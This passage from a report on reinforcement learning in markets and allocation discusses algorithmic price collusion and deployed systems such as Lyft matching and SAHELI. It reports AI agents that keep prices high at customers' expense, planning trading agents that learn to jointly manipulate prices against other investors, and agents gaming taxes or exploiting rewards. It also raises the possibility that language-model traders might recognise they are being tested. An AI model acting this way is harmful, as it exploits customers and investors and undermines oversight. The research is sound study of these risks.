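Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers to check this interpretation. Prices again ended high, on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. After a forced undercut, prices fell and then recovered as before, and the undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. The researchers then switched learning off and ran further tests on the same sellers.

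When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Retaliating against a rival for charging more does nothing to discourage undercutting, although a punishment rule could in theory react to any departure from the usual price. The researchers also matched each trained seller with a scripted one that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers undercut the scripted seller, losing a profitable arrangement.

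The return to high prices has a simpler explanation than forgiveness after a punishment. With learning off, the two sellers' last prices determine their next ones, so each pair can only move among 225 combinations of prices. In 89% of pairs, all of these combinations eventually lead back to the same price or cycle of prices, whatever caused the disturbance. Even pairs of sellers with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials.

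The most direct test is to calculate a seller's most profitable reply to its rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could do this because a rival that has stopped learning is an ordinary, fixed environment. The best reply raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, so sellers would have gained by undercutting in the right way. They did not learn to do so because, as exploration faded, they visited only a few combinations of prices, and the rest of each table kept values from early in training. This is the problem of neglected actions from the Background section, except that here it benefits the agents at their customers' expense.

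The 17.5% gain overstates what a real competitor could easily achieve, since calculating the best reply requires knowing the rival's entire policy. In five pairs trained until their policies had stabilised, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4%. Retaliation does make the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, and these results cover only one type of learner in one simulated market. Within that market, however, they make it hard to argue that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

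The explanation matters for the choice of remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so replacing one firm's agent might be enough to break the pattern. But the pattern might return. Calvano and colleagues had earlier paired sellers this way and let them keep learning, and profits dropped to about 20% of the possible gain before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods.

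The size of the effect also depends on how many prices the agents can choose from, and real firms would rarely have the same number as in the experiment. With 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, the price index fell from 64% to 23%.

### Faster learners

Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about a million periods to reach stable high prices. At one price change an hour, that is more than a century, so critics doubted that the result applied to real markets. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the sellers' table of estimates with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks. With this method, each observation also updates the estimates for similar prices, and the agent learns where it needs to explore. Some pairs of sellers reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes.

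The gains were smaller, averaging about 30% of the way to monopoly profit over 100 runs, less than random pricing would give. Frick also forced one-period undercuts and found that 36% of them were unprofitable. On its own, this is weak evidence that the agents had learned to punish, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from undercutting anyway. Frick does find retaliation in the runs where the undercut was unprofitable, but the sellers in the audit passed the same one-period test without a workable threat.

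Frick mentions an even faster case, in which sellers trained with PPO exceeded 80% of the possible gain in around 5,000 periods, or seven months, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A competitor that had learned differently could easily undercut such a seller, so the high prices would probably not last once one entered the market, but customers could overpay until then.

### How a faulty demand model raises prices

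Many firms set prices with a method much simpler than reinforcement learning over long horizons. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable, add the result to the data and fit the curve again. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this routine can raise prices without threats or long-term planning, because the demand curve leaves out competitors' prices.

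To illustrate the error, suppose that the invented courier firm and its rival have each tried fees of $9 and $11. The firm fits a straight line to its own fees and orders. The table compares two possible histories.

| Rival's fee in the data | Firm's orders at $9 | Firm's orders at $11 | Fitted line | Fee that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied independently | 8 on average | 6 on average | 17 − fee | $8.50 |
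| Always matched the firm's | 7.5 | 6.5 | 12 − 0.5 × fee | $12 |

In the upper row, the rival's changes average out and the line correctly shows that each extra dollar costs the firm one unit of orders. In the lower row, the rival raised its fee whenever the firm did, so few customers left. The firm mistakes this for loyal demand and chooses the monopoly price. In general, the fitted slope is

−b + c × Cov(p, r) / Var(p)

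where p is the firm's price and r the rival's, b is the true effect of the firm's own price, and c is the effect of the rival's. The more closely the prices move together, the less sensitive customers appear to be.

Firms can end up charging more than the competitive price even if they start by experimenting independently. Suppose both courier firms start with the independent history, one day for each combination of fees. Each firm's first fit gives a fee of $8.50, so both charge it on the same day. Their data now contain a day on which both fees were unusually low, which makes the fees positively correlated, and the second fit gives $9.08. Later fits give $9.15 and $9.19, and by the sixth the fee is $9.22, about 15% above the competitive $8. Neither firm has observed the other's fee or tried to coordinate with it.

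Baek and colleagues prove that this happens whenever symmetric firms with linear demand start with sufficiently similar average prices on the same side of the competitive price. They also calculate where prices end up in the long run if all firms start from the same average and vary their prices only slightly at first. Prices stay at that average if it is between the competitive and monopoly prices, but rise to the monopoly price if it is below the competitive price. The rise goes that far because the firms raise their prices together until those prices are almost perfectly correlated. In the courier example, starting at $7 would therefore be worse for customers than starting at $9.

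They then simulated the Boston rental market with 801 representative homes as separate sellers. Rents ended above the competitive level for a wide range of starting rents, and were already above it after five rounds of price-setting. The increase was smallest when sellers began close to the competitive level. The simulation illustrates what the routine could do in such a market. It isn't evidence of what Boston's landlords have done, because it assumes that the rents observed there were competitive and that monopoly rents would be about 25% higher.

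Wu and Zeevi are more sceptical that ignoring competitors leads reliably to high prices. In their model, sellers add random variation to their prices throughout. If the variation never fades, prices converge to the competitive level, because the independent variation keeps weakening the correlation. If it fades gradually, many outcomes are possible. Of three simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one somewhere between. When one seller varied its prices much more than the other, results clustered around the competitive price. These findings are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues, because the sellers in that paper experiment only at the start.

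A firm also has a selfish reason to model its competitors. Wu and Zeevi prove that sellers who model rivals' prices earn more than sellers in the same market who don't, and that if every seller models them, the market converges to competitive prices. The firm still needs to vary its own price independently, because no regression can separate the effects of two fees that have always moved together. In the courier example, random changes with a standard deviation of $1 around the competitive fee would cost the firm only about 1.6% of its profit.

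### Evidence from German petrol stations

The most important field evidence is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when stations and their nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. The increase built up over a couple of years.

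This pattern suggests that the interaction between algorithms matters, because software that simply set better prices should have helped a lone adopter too. The slow rise also fits learning, but it doesn't show what the algorithms learned. Retaliation, sellers that stopped exploring and demand models that ignore rivals would all raise margins mainly where two algorithms compete. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, market data record only how one group of algorithms behaved together. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need access to the algorithms to disturb their prices and match them with unfamiliar rivals.

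### Language models as sellers

Firms can now hand pricing to a language model by describing the task in words. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when competing firms use different models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds in a market like Calvano and colleagues', with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each model received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the last 20 rounds of everyone's prices, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself. The models could not communicate. Their parameters stayed fixed, so they adapted only through this input.

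Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times. In the table, the profit column shows average profit on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). The last column shows customers' benefit on a scale from 0% at monopoly prices to 100% at competitive prices.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Customers' benefit |
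|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 32% |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 94% |

The GPT market shows why profit alone is a poor test for collusion. Its sellers earned less than competitive profits, but only because their prices usually drifted so high that buyers left. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini seller had started. Customers in both markets did worse on average than they would have under a monopolist.

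Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but the mixture of Gemini and Claude gave sellers the highest profits of the eleven combinations Lee tested. Each combination had only 20 runs, so most of the differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts could be due to chance. The low profits in the market with one of each model are the best-supported effect.

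In mixed markets, the model that kept prices high did not gain the most. When Gemini met DeepSeek, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek's sellers 87% of the possible gain and Gemini's 59%. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

Gemini's losses persisted because it rarely retaliated. After round 30, it cut its price following only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude did so following 18%. These sellers still sustained high prices, which is further evidence that prices can stay high without punishment. Their notes often mentioned cooperation, and about a fifth of Claude's and Gemini's notes contained some form of the word "collusion". Lee treats the notes as description, not proof of motive, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of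 its choices.

The ranking will probably be out of date soon. It comes from one prompt and small models available in September 2026, and stronger models that reason before each decision may behave differently. The invented courier firm could not rely on this table to choose a supplier, but it could run the same kind of experiment with the models its competitors are likely to use.

### Trading agents that hold back

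In a financial market, by contrast, traders with private information about an asset's value can collude by trading less. Each trader profits by buying before the price rises, but the purchases themselves push the price up. If several informed traders all buy heavily, they quickly use up the profit. A cartel would buy less, so the price would reflect its members' information more slowly.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced informed traders with Q-learning agents in a simulated market. The agents earned profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Goldstein explains that this happened when the level of noise, meaning random trading by others, was low or high, but not when it was intermediate.

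When there was little noise, the agents learned to limit their trading because heavy trading by one would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. This explanation resembles the punishment account of the pricing experiments. The audit's methods, such as pairing agents from different training runs, would be a useful way to test it.

When there was a lot of noise, the cause was a bias in learning that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity", in which bad luck can permanently put agents off aggressive trading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large trade earns 10 on average and a small one 8, and that the agent's estimates are correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, one large trade that loses 60 lowers the agent's estimate for large trades from 10 to 3. The agent switches to small trades and, once exploration has faded, never makes the large trades that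 would correct the estimate. A lucky large trade has no lasting effect, because the agent keeps making large trades and the estimate returns to about 10.

In both cases, other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices contain less information about what assets are worth.

### Trading agents that learn to manipulate a price

The agents in that experiment only reacted to past results. In a follow-up study, the same researchers gave trading agents the ability to plan by anticipating how their current trades would affect later opportunities. The market also included positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that when these investors were numerous or active enough to have a strong effect, the planning agents learned to jointly move prices away from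 the asset's real value and profit from the investors who followed. The agents were not rewarded for manipulation itself and had not been given a way to communicate.

This is surprising because such a scheme should be fragile. Once the price is far from its real value, each participant has a reason to abandon the others. Punishing a participant who defects early is also difficult, since the price may not yet have moved far enough for retaliation to cause a large loss. Goldstein notes that agents without planning did not produce the same price path. As in Bob's case in the previous section, looking further ahead made influence worthwhile.

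Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the research in October as showing what informed AI speculators could do, but all the evidence comes from simulation. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. But a policy also depends on the other traders it learned with, and it can transfer badly to new ones, as it did for the pricing sellers that failed with unfamiliar partners. Goldstein's argument might also not hold for language-model traders, which might recognise that they are being tested.

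In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices, each with a different reward function, and deliberately rewarded one kind for manipulation. The manipulators produced the fewest but longest episodes of market stress, while agents that followed the crowd produced frequent, short ones. This difference may help market operators recognise manipulation, but the study doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for profit would start manipulating.

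### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, and high prices alone usually don't break it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Firms that agree to fix prices through software therefore face the same legal risk as firms that agree in person, but the agents in these experiments made no agreement. Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent where algorithms trade. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that a pair of pricing agents is harder to treat as if it had an agreement when there is no punishment rule, even though customers pay just as much. Assigning liability by conduct or profit would also be awkward, because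 in Lee's mixed markets the sellers that held prices up often earned less than those that followed just below them.

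## Allocating stock, drivers, energy and public services

An allocation agent, like the invented courier agent, decides who gets something scarce, so an error in its reward can take a service from some people and give it to others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that working examples of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few are well documented. The table describes four systems that organisations have used or tested in the field.

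| System | State | Action | Reward | What changes | How the agent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's matching of drivers and riders | A driver's location, the time, and nearby supply and demand | Serve a rider or wait | The driver's earnings from the trip | Demand and the number of drivers | Updates its values every few seconds |
| Amazon's stock ordering | Past demand, prices, costs and delivery times | How much of each product to order | Sales revenue minus purchase costs | Seasons, trends and competitors' prices | Reads the history as an input |
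| Cooling of commercial buildings | About 50 readings of equipment, weather and load | Temperature settings, and which machines run | Minus the energy used | Weather and occupancy | Retrains daily on all its data |
| Health workers' calls in India | Whether each woman listened to a recorded message that week | Whom to call | The number of women who listened | Women's interest fades | Ranks the women again each week |

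### Matching drivers and riders

Every few seconds, Lyft gives each possible pair of driver and rider a weight, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the company began to learn these weights. Leaving out cancellations, the weight of a trip is

r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, and V(s) is what a driver at place and time s can expect to earn over the next few hours. The trip ends at s′.

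Suppose a courier is in a district worth 100. One order pays 12 and ends in a suburb worth 90, and another pays 8 and ends in the centre, worth 104. Without discounting, the orders' weights are 12 + 90 − 100 = 2 and 8 + 104 − 100 = 12, so the agent prefers the order that pays less.

After each match, Lyft updates V(s), its estimate of a place's value, much as Q-learning updates its table. When a driver waits, the reward is zero and the estimate for that place falls. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels within days.

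Lyft tested the method by switching it on and off for whole regions. It could not test it on half of its riders, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. In the 2021 tests, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and riders' cancellations fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

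Lyft staff wrote most of this account, but they admit that an early version made poor matches in a non-trivial number of cases. Switching every few hours also can't show how drivers would change their habits over several months.

Rawat reports that a similar system at the Chinese company DiDi raised drivers' income by 1.3% on average in a two-week test in five cities, but results for individual cities ranged from a 2.0% gain to a 0.7% loss. The loss was in one of the two smallest markets.

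### Ordering stock

An ordering agent learns from past sales, but sales can't exceed the stock available, so they understate demand when a product runs out. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing demand at Amazon from visits to product pages. Suppose a page had 600 visits and 30 sales while the product was in stock, then 400 visits after it ran out. At the same rate of 5%, those 400 visits would have led to 20 more sales, so the estimated demand is 50.

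They assume that demand, prices and delivery times don't depend on Amazon's orders. They can then replay any ordering policy against the corrected history, without risky exploration. The resulting policy did better than standard reinforcement learning and a classic ordering rule, in simulation and in real deployments. However, the effects of a new policy are slow to measure. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains that changes in Amazon's buying take weeks to affect revenue, and that a policy often improves one measure while worsening another.

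*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a reinforcement learning agent has managed all the stock that the Chinese company Alibaba controls on its shopping site Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The agent's network sets a target stock level, and the order is the target minus everything in stock or on its way, or zero if that is negative. This prevents obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is full.

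Alibaba aims to retrain the agent every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which combines a sliding window with a fixed schedule. The window excludes data from the same season a year earlier.

Compared with a simulation of the old system, the agent reduced the average time products spent in stock in April 2025 by one day for imported goods and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in how often they ran out. An earlier pilot showed a reduction of 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. *ORPR* (2025) reports lower costs and faster turnover in a 30-day trial at JD.com, another Chinese retailer. The trial compared the agent's products with similar ones but did not assign products to the agent at random.

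Mao and colleagues apply RestartQ-UCB, their restarting form of Q-learning, to a simplified shop by proving a theorem rather than running an experiment. The shop sells a series of related products, such as successive phone models, and the variation budget measures how much demand differs between them. Stock arrives as soon as the shop orders it.

The shop pays a penalty for each lost sale but never sees how many it lost. Suppose the penalty is 5, the stock is 10 and demand is 14. The shop loses four sales, for a penalty of 20 that it can't observe. If we add 5 for every unit of demand, the total becomes −20 + 70 = 50, which is 5 times the 10 units sold. The shop can observe that number, and the addition is the same on average for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps the same bound on dynamic regret with this change.

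Their proof and Amazon's method share a weakness. If customers who find empty shelves start shopping elsewhere, future demand depends on the ordering policy, and neither the replayed history nor the added term is reliable.

### Cooling buildings

Data-centre cooling is a famous application of machine learning, but there is less evidence that it has used reinforcement learning than this fame suggests. Rawat does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed case, because no public primary source establishes that reinforcement learning controlled it. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a related method used in a large commercial system. The method learned a linear model of the data centre and used it to plan fan speeds and water flow. As of September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags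 behind algorithm development.

The better evidence comes from ordinary commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two sites. According to Rawat, the agent and the existing controller alternated daily for about three months.

The agent uses several networks to predict energy use and the readings that must stay within limits. It considers an action only if

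μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a reading, σ is the disagreement between the networks, α sets the level of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 24°C, the average prediction is 23.5, σ is 0.3 and α is 2. The result is 24.1, so the agent rejects the action. If no action passes, the existing controller takes over. The tests took place in mild seasons, and savings were larger in cooler weather, so a hot summer might bring less.

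### Choosing whom to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months, and health workers can call only a few of the others each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that has chosen whom to call since 2022.

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit. It models each woman as an MDP with two states, engaged and not engaged, and her state can change whether or not anyone calls her. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model uses details such as her age, income and language to predict how likely she is to change state with and without a call.

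The system then calculates a Whittle index for each woman, which is the smallest reward for not calling her that would make not calling as attractive as calling. It calls the women with the highest indices. Suppose one woman has a 10% chance of listening next week without a call and a 50% chance with one, and another has chances of 10% and 15%. If we ignore later weeks, the first woman gets the call because it would raise her chance of listening by more.

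ARMMAN ran two randomised trials. The table shows how far each method reduced the loss of engagement, compared with making no calls.

| Trial | Method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Calling women in turn | 5% |
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Restless bandit, with a model trained to predict accurately | 32% |
| 9,000 women, 6 weeks of calls | Restless bandit, with a model trained to predict accurately | 10% |
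| 9,000 women, 6 weeks of calls | Restless bandit, with a model trained to produce good call lists | 31% |

The same kind of model achieved 32% in one trial and 10% in the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the second trial, the best method made 1,800 calls and prevented 560 lost weeks of listening, or about one week for every three calls.

### What the rewards leave out

Each reward leaves out something people care about. The table lists risks that follow from the reward formulas, not measured harms.

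| System | What the reward leaves out | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Access to rides wherever people want to go | Riders going to areas where drivers earn little |
| Amazon | The importance of a product beyond its profit | Customers who rely on products with low margins |
| Alibaba | How many customers find an empty shelf | Customers on the busiest days |
| Building cooling | Any comfort beyond the required limits | People who work or live there |
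| SAHELI | Health, and who needs help most | Women whose listening a call would barely change |

Alibaba's reward measures shortages by the share of days that end with a product out of stock, so a day when 500 customers cannot buy the product counts the same as a day when five cannot. The company, not its customers, also decided that the agent should accept roughly two extra days of stock to lower that share by one percentage point.

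SAHELI is unusual because its developers later checked a result closer to the true objective. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) noted that they had always measured success by listening. A later study interviewed 1,554 people three months after the expected birth, and compared women SAHELI had selected and called with similar women who got no call. The average score for still taking calcium was 0.31 with calls and 0.24 without (p = 0.04). For iron the scores were 0.28 and 0.23, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

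These results are modest evidence that the calls improved health behaviour. Verma and colleagues highlight three questions from a survey that covered various topics, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance. The women also reported their own behaviour, and those who had received a call may have been more likely to give the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

The clearest documented harm from a poor proxy in allocation comes from a prediction system, not from reinforcement learning. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software used predicted health costs as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients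 lower scores. Correcting this would have raised their share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cost predictions were reasonably accurate, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem. An agent that learned from its own decisions could make the problem worse, because patients who got less care would generate lower costs, and the new data would seem to confirm that they needed less care.

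### When people respond to the rule

People also adjust to an allocation rule once they understand it. Drivers may wait where the best trips start, and patients may learn which answers move them up a list. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasts of a new policy's effects can be wrong if they rely on relationships found in past data, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

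Performative reinforcement learning builds this response into the model. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. Let V(π, π′) be the return of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. Two kinds of policy then need separate names:

- A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(π, π), so it does best in the world it creates.
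- A performatively stable policy π has no rival with a higher return in the world that π created. Retraining would find nothing better.

They show with a one-state example that these can differ. In a version for the invented courier firm, the share of couriers sent to the suburbs affects how crowded each area is.

| Share sent to the suburbs | Deliveries per hour, suburbs | Deliveries per hour, centre | Average |
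|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The best share is 25%. But an agent that retrains on data from that policy learns that the centre does better and sends everyone there. The average falls to 4, and because the two areas now look equal, further retraining leaves the policy unchanged. The firm can't tell from its data that this policy is worse.

Retraining may also never settle. If whichever district gets all the couriers becomes the worse one, each round of retraining sends them all to the other. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the training objective includes a strong enough penalty. The penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions, so each new policy moves less. Its weight λ must satisfy

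λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to a change in the policy.

This condition is very strict. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if each reward is at most 1. With a penalty that large, an agent would spread its actions out and almost ignore the reward. Retraining can settle under weaker conditions, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

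Even if retraining converges, the stable policy may be a poor one. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), repeated retraining stayed at its random starting policy, which was already stable, while a method that aimed for the optimal policy improved on it. People may also take time to respond to a policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this delay by letting the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy. A firm that retrains too soon would then be learning from people's behavior while they are still adjusting.

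### Simulated taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to set taxes that account for people's responses. It simulated workers who gather materials, trade and build houses. The workers learned to maximise their own welfare while a planner learned to set income taxes, so each side adapted to the other. In a simple one-step economy, the planner found the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In the more complex world, it achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the standard formulas did. A 2020 version of the work reported a 16% improvement in this trade-off.

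The workers also learned to game the taxes, for instance by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner still did better than the alternatives, which suggests that training against agents who respond can make a policy harder to exploit. But the simulation had only a few workers and no real firms, families or elections. The planner's success addresses the Lucas critique only for simulated workers, whose goals the researchers wrote. The planner's reward is a proxy too, because someone had to decide how much weight to give equality.

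### How much exploitation happens in practice

Most clear evidence of reward exploitation in allocation comes from simulations, such as the one in which a motorway agent raised average speed by stopping cars on the slip road. The main accounts of the deployed systems in this section describe no clear case of an agent exploiting its reward. Lyft's early mismatches came from a model that left out parts of the marketplace, and the health-cost software was not an agent.

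Part of the explanation may be that these agents have few ways to misbehave. Lyft's agent sets weights for an existing matching program, Alibaba's chooses a target stock level, and the cooling agent hands control back when it finds no safe action. These limits probably prevent many of the exploits that agents find in games or when using computers.

But the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that exploitation is rare. The organisations that built these systems, or their partners, wrote most of the reports, and most of the results cover measures close to the reward. A company that trains an agent on drivers' earnings and then reports revenue is unlikely to notice if people in one suburb stop getting rides.

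## Testing the agent before release and monitoring it afterwards

A company needs a measurement planned in advance and independent of the agent's reward to notice that one suburb has stopped getting rides. Designers can find some problems before release by deliberately changing a simulated environment. Limits on the agent can contain others at release, and the company has to find the rest through regular audits.

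### Changing a test environment on purpose

In a simulator, unlike in a log, the designer knows exactly when conditions changed and by how much. NS-Gym, a toolkit by Keplinger and colleagues, adds such changes to standard test problems. One function sets when a parameter changes and another sets how, so a designer can test the same loss of engine power all at once or in many small steps. The agent plans in a frozen copy of the environment and acts in the changing one, so it can't learn about changes before they happen.

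A test should warn the agent about changes in its environment only if it will get the same warnings in operation. When the weight of a pole kept changing in a balancing task, a standard planning method scored 703 when told of the changes and 149 when not told. The ranking of methods also depended on the problem. In two tasks with the same chance of slipping, a cautious planner called RATS scored 0.97 to AlphaZero's 0.39 on a frozen lake, but −0.01 to AlphaZero's 0.92 on a slippery bridge.

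Suppose a courier firm runs a 30-day simulation in which a bridge closes after day 10. The best possible policy makes 5 deliveries an hour before the closure and 4 after it. The firm counts an agent as recovered when it reaches 90% of the best possible rate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per hour, days 1–10 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Days 11–15 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Days 16–30 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Average reward | 3.92 | 3.90 |
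| Dynamic regret per hour | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Recovery time | 5 days | None needed |

Average reward and dynamic regret are almost the same for both agents, and only the recovery time shows agent A's five bad days. Dynamic regret is still useful because it accounts for the closure, which lowers even a perfect agent's average reward.

The changes must also be far enough apart to measure recovery from each one. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) simulated a car joining a motorway and counted safety violations in the 1,000 steps after each change in traffic, then again 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it. But the traffic changed every two steps on average, so both windows contained hundreds of further changes. An ordinary agent's violation rate was 6.9% in the early window and 7.0% in the late one, but these rates don't measure how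 it recovers from a single change.

### Estimating a new policy's value from an ageing log

A firm can also use its log to estimate how a new policy would perform. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is importance weighting. Suppose the old courier policy chose the suburbs in 20% of decisions and the new one chooses them in 60%. Each logged suburban trip then counts three times, and each trip elsewhere counts half. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a shift of ten suburban trips counts 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times. A few unusual shifts can therefore dominate the estimate.

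Even a precise estimate describes only the period when the firm collected the data. Prognosticator, the forecasting method described earlier, extends the trend in past estimates, but it assumes that the agent didn't cause the trend. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its example, a robot receives a reward of 8 a day for walking to its task and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. If each day of running reduced both rewards by 1%, running would earn more than walking on any given day, but after 48 days a robot that always walked would have earned more in total than one that always ran.

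A log from a robot that mostly walked shows only slow wear, so extending its trend would make running look too good. Their method, OPEN, corrects for this:

1. For each past period, estimate by importance weighting what the new policy would have earned.
2. For each pair of consecutive periods, apply a further weight for how likely the new policy was to take the actions logged in the earlier one. This estimates how performance would change with the new policy in charge.
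3. Smooth each estimate by predicting it from the previous one, because noise would otherwise hide the trend.
4. Fit the relationship between one period's performance and the next, and use it to forecast future periods.

OPEN depends on three assumptions. First, performance must keep changing in the same way, and current performance must be enough to predict how it changes. A new competitor could violate this assumption. Second, the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one would take. Third, performance estimates in consecutive periods must be correlated, or the smoothing step won't work. In simulations that included insulin dosing and air ambulances, OPEN was generally more accurate than Prognosticator, but its estimates sometimes became very noisy when conditions changed fast.

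A simpler method may be enough when conditions recur. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) can estimate a policy's value for next Saturday, for example, by weighting records from past Saturdays and using a model of rewards to adjust for other differences. The method was more accurate than Prognosticator on synthetic and real recommendation data. However, the log must contain the relevant kind of day, and narrow categories leave few records, since a year's log has 52 Saturdays but only one Christmas Eve. The method also covers only single decisions and ignores changes that the agent causes.

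### Limiting the agent at release

Log estimates can justify a small trial, but the firm still needs protection against a bad update, and PPO provides some by limiting each update. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, which is simpler than measuring the distance between whole policies. With a limit of 20%, training gains nothing from raising a probability by more than a fifth in one update. If a bridge closes and a detour that the courier agent chose 1% of the time becomes the best route, at that rate the agent needs about 22 updates to choose it half the time.

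Small updates add up, so this limit doesn't keep the agent close to a policy that the firm trusts. The firm should also limit the policy's total distance from the last version that passed an audit. After a large change in the city, the best policy may lie outside that limit, and the agent can't reach it until someone approves a new reference version.

When an agent adapts slowly, the limit on its policy updates may be too tight, but there can be other causes. *PPO-BR* (2025) argues that a fixed clipping limit can hold back early training and still allow overly large changes later. However, *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) tested three fixed strengths of the KL penalty and one that declined over time, and none restored PPO's ability to keep learning.

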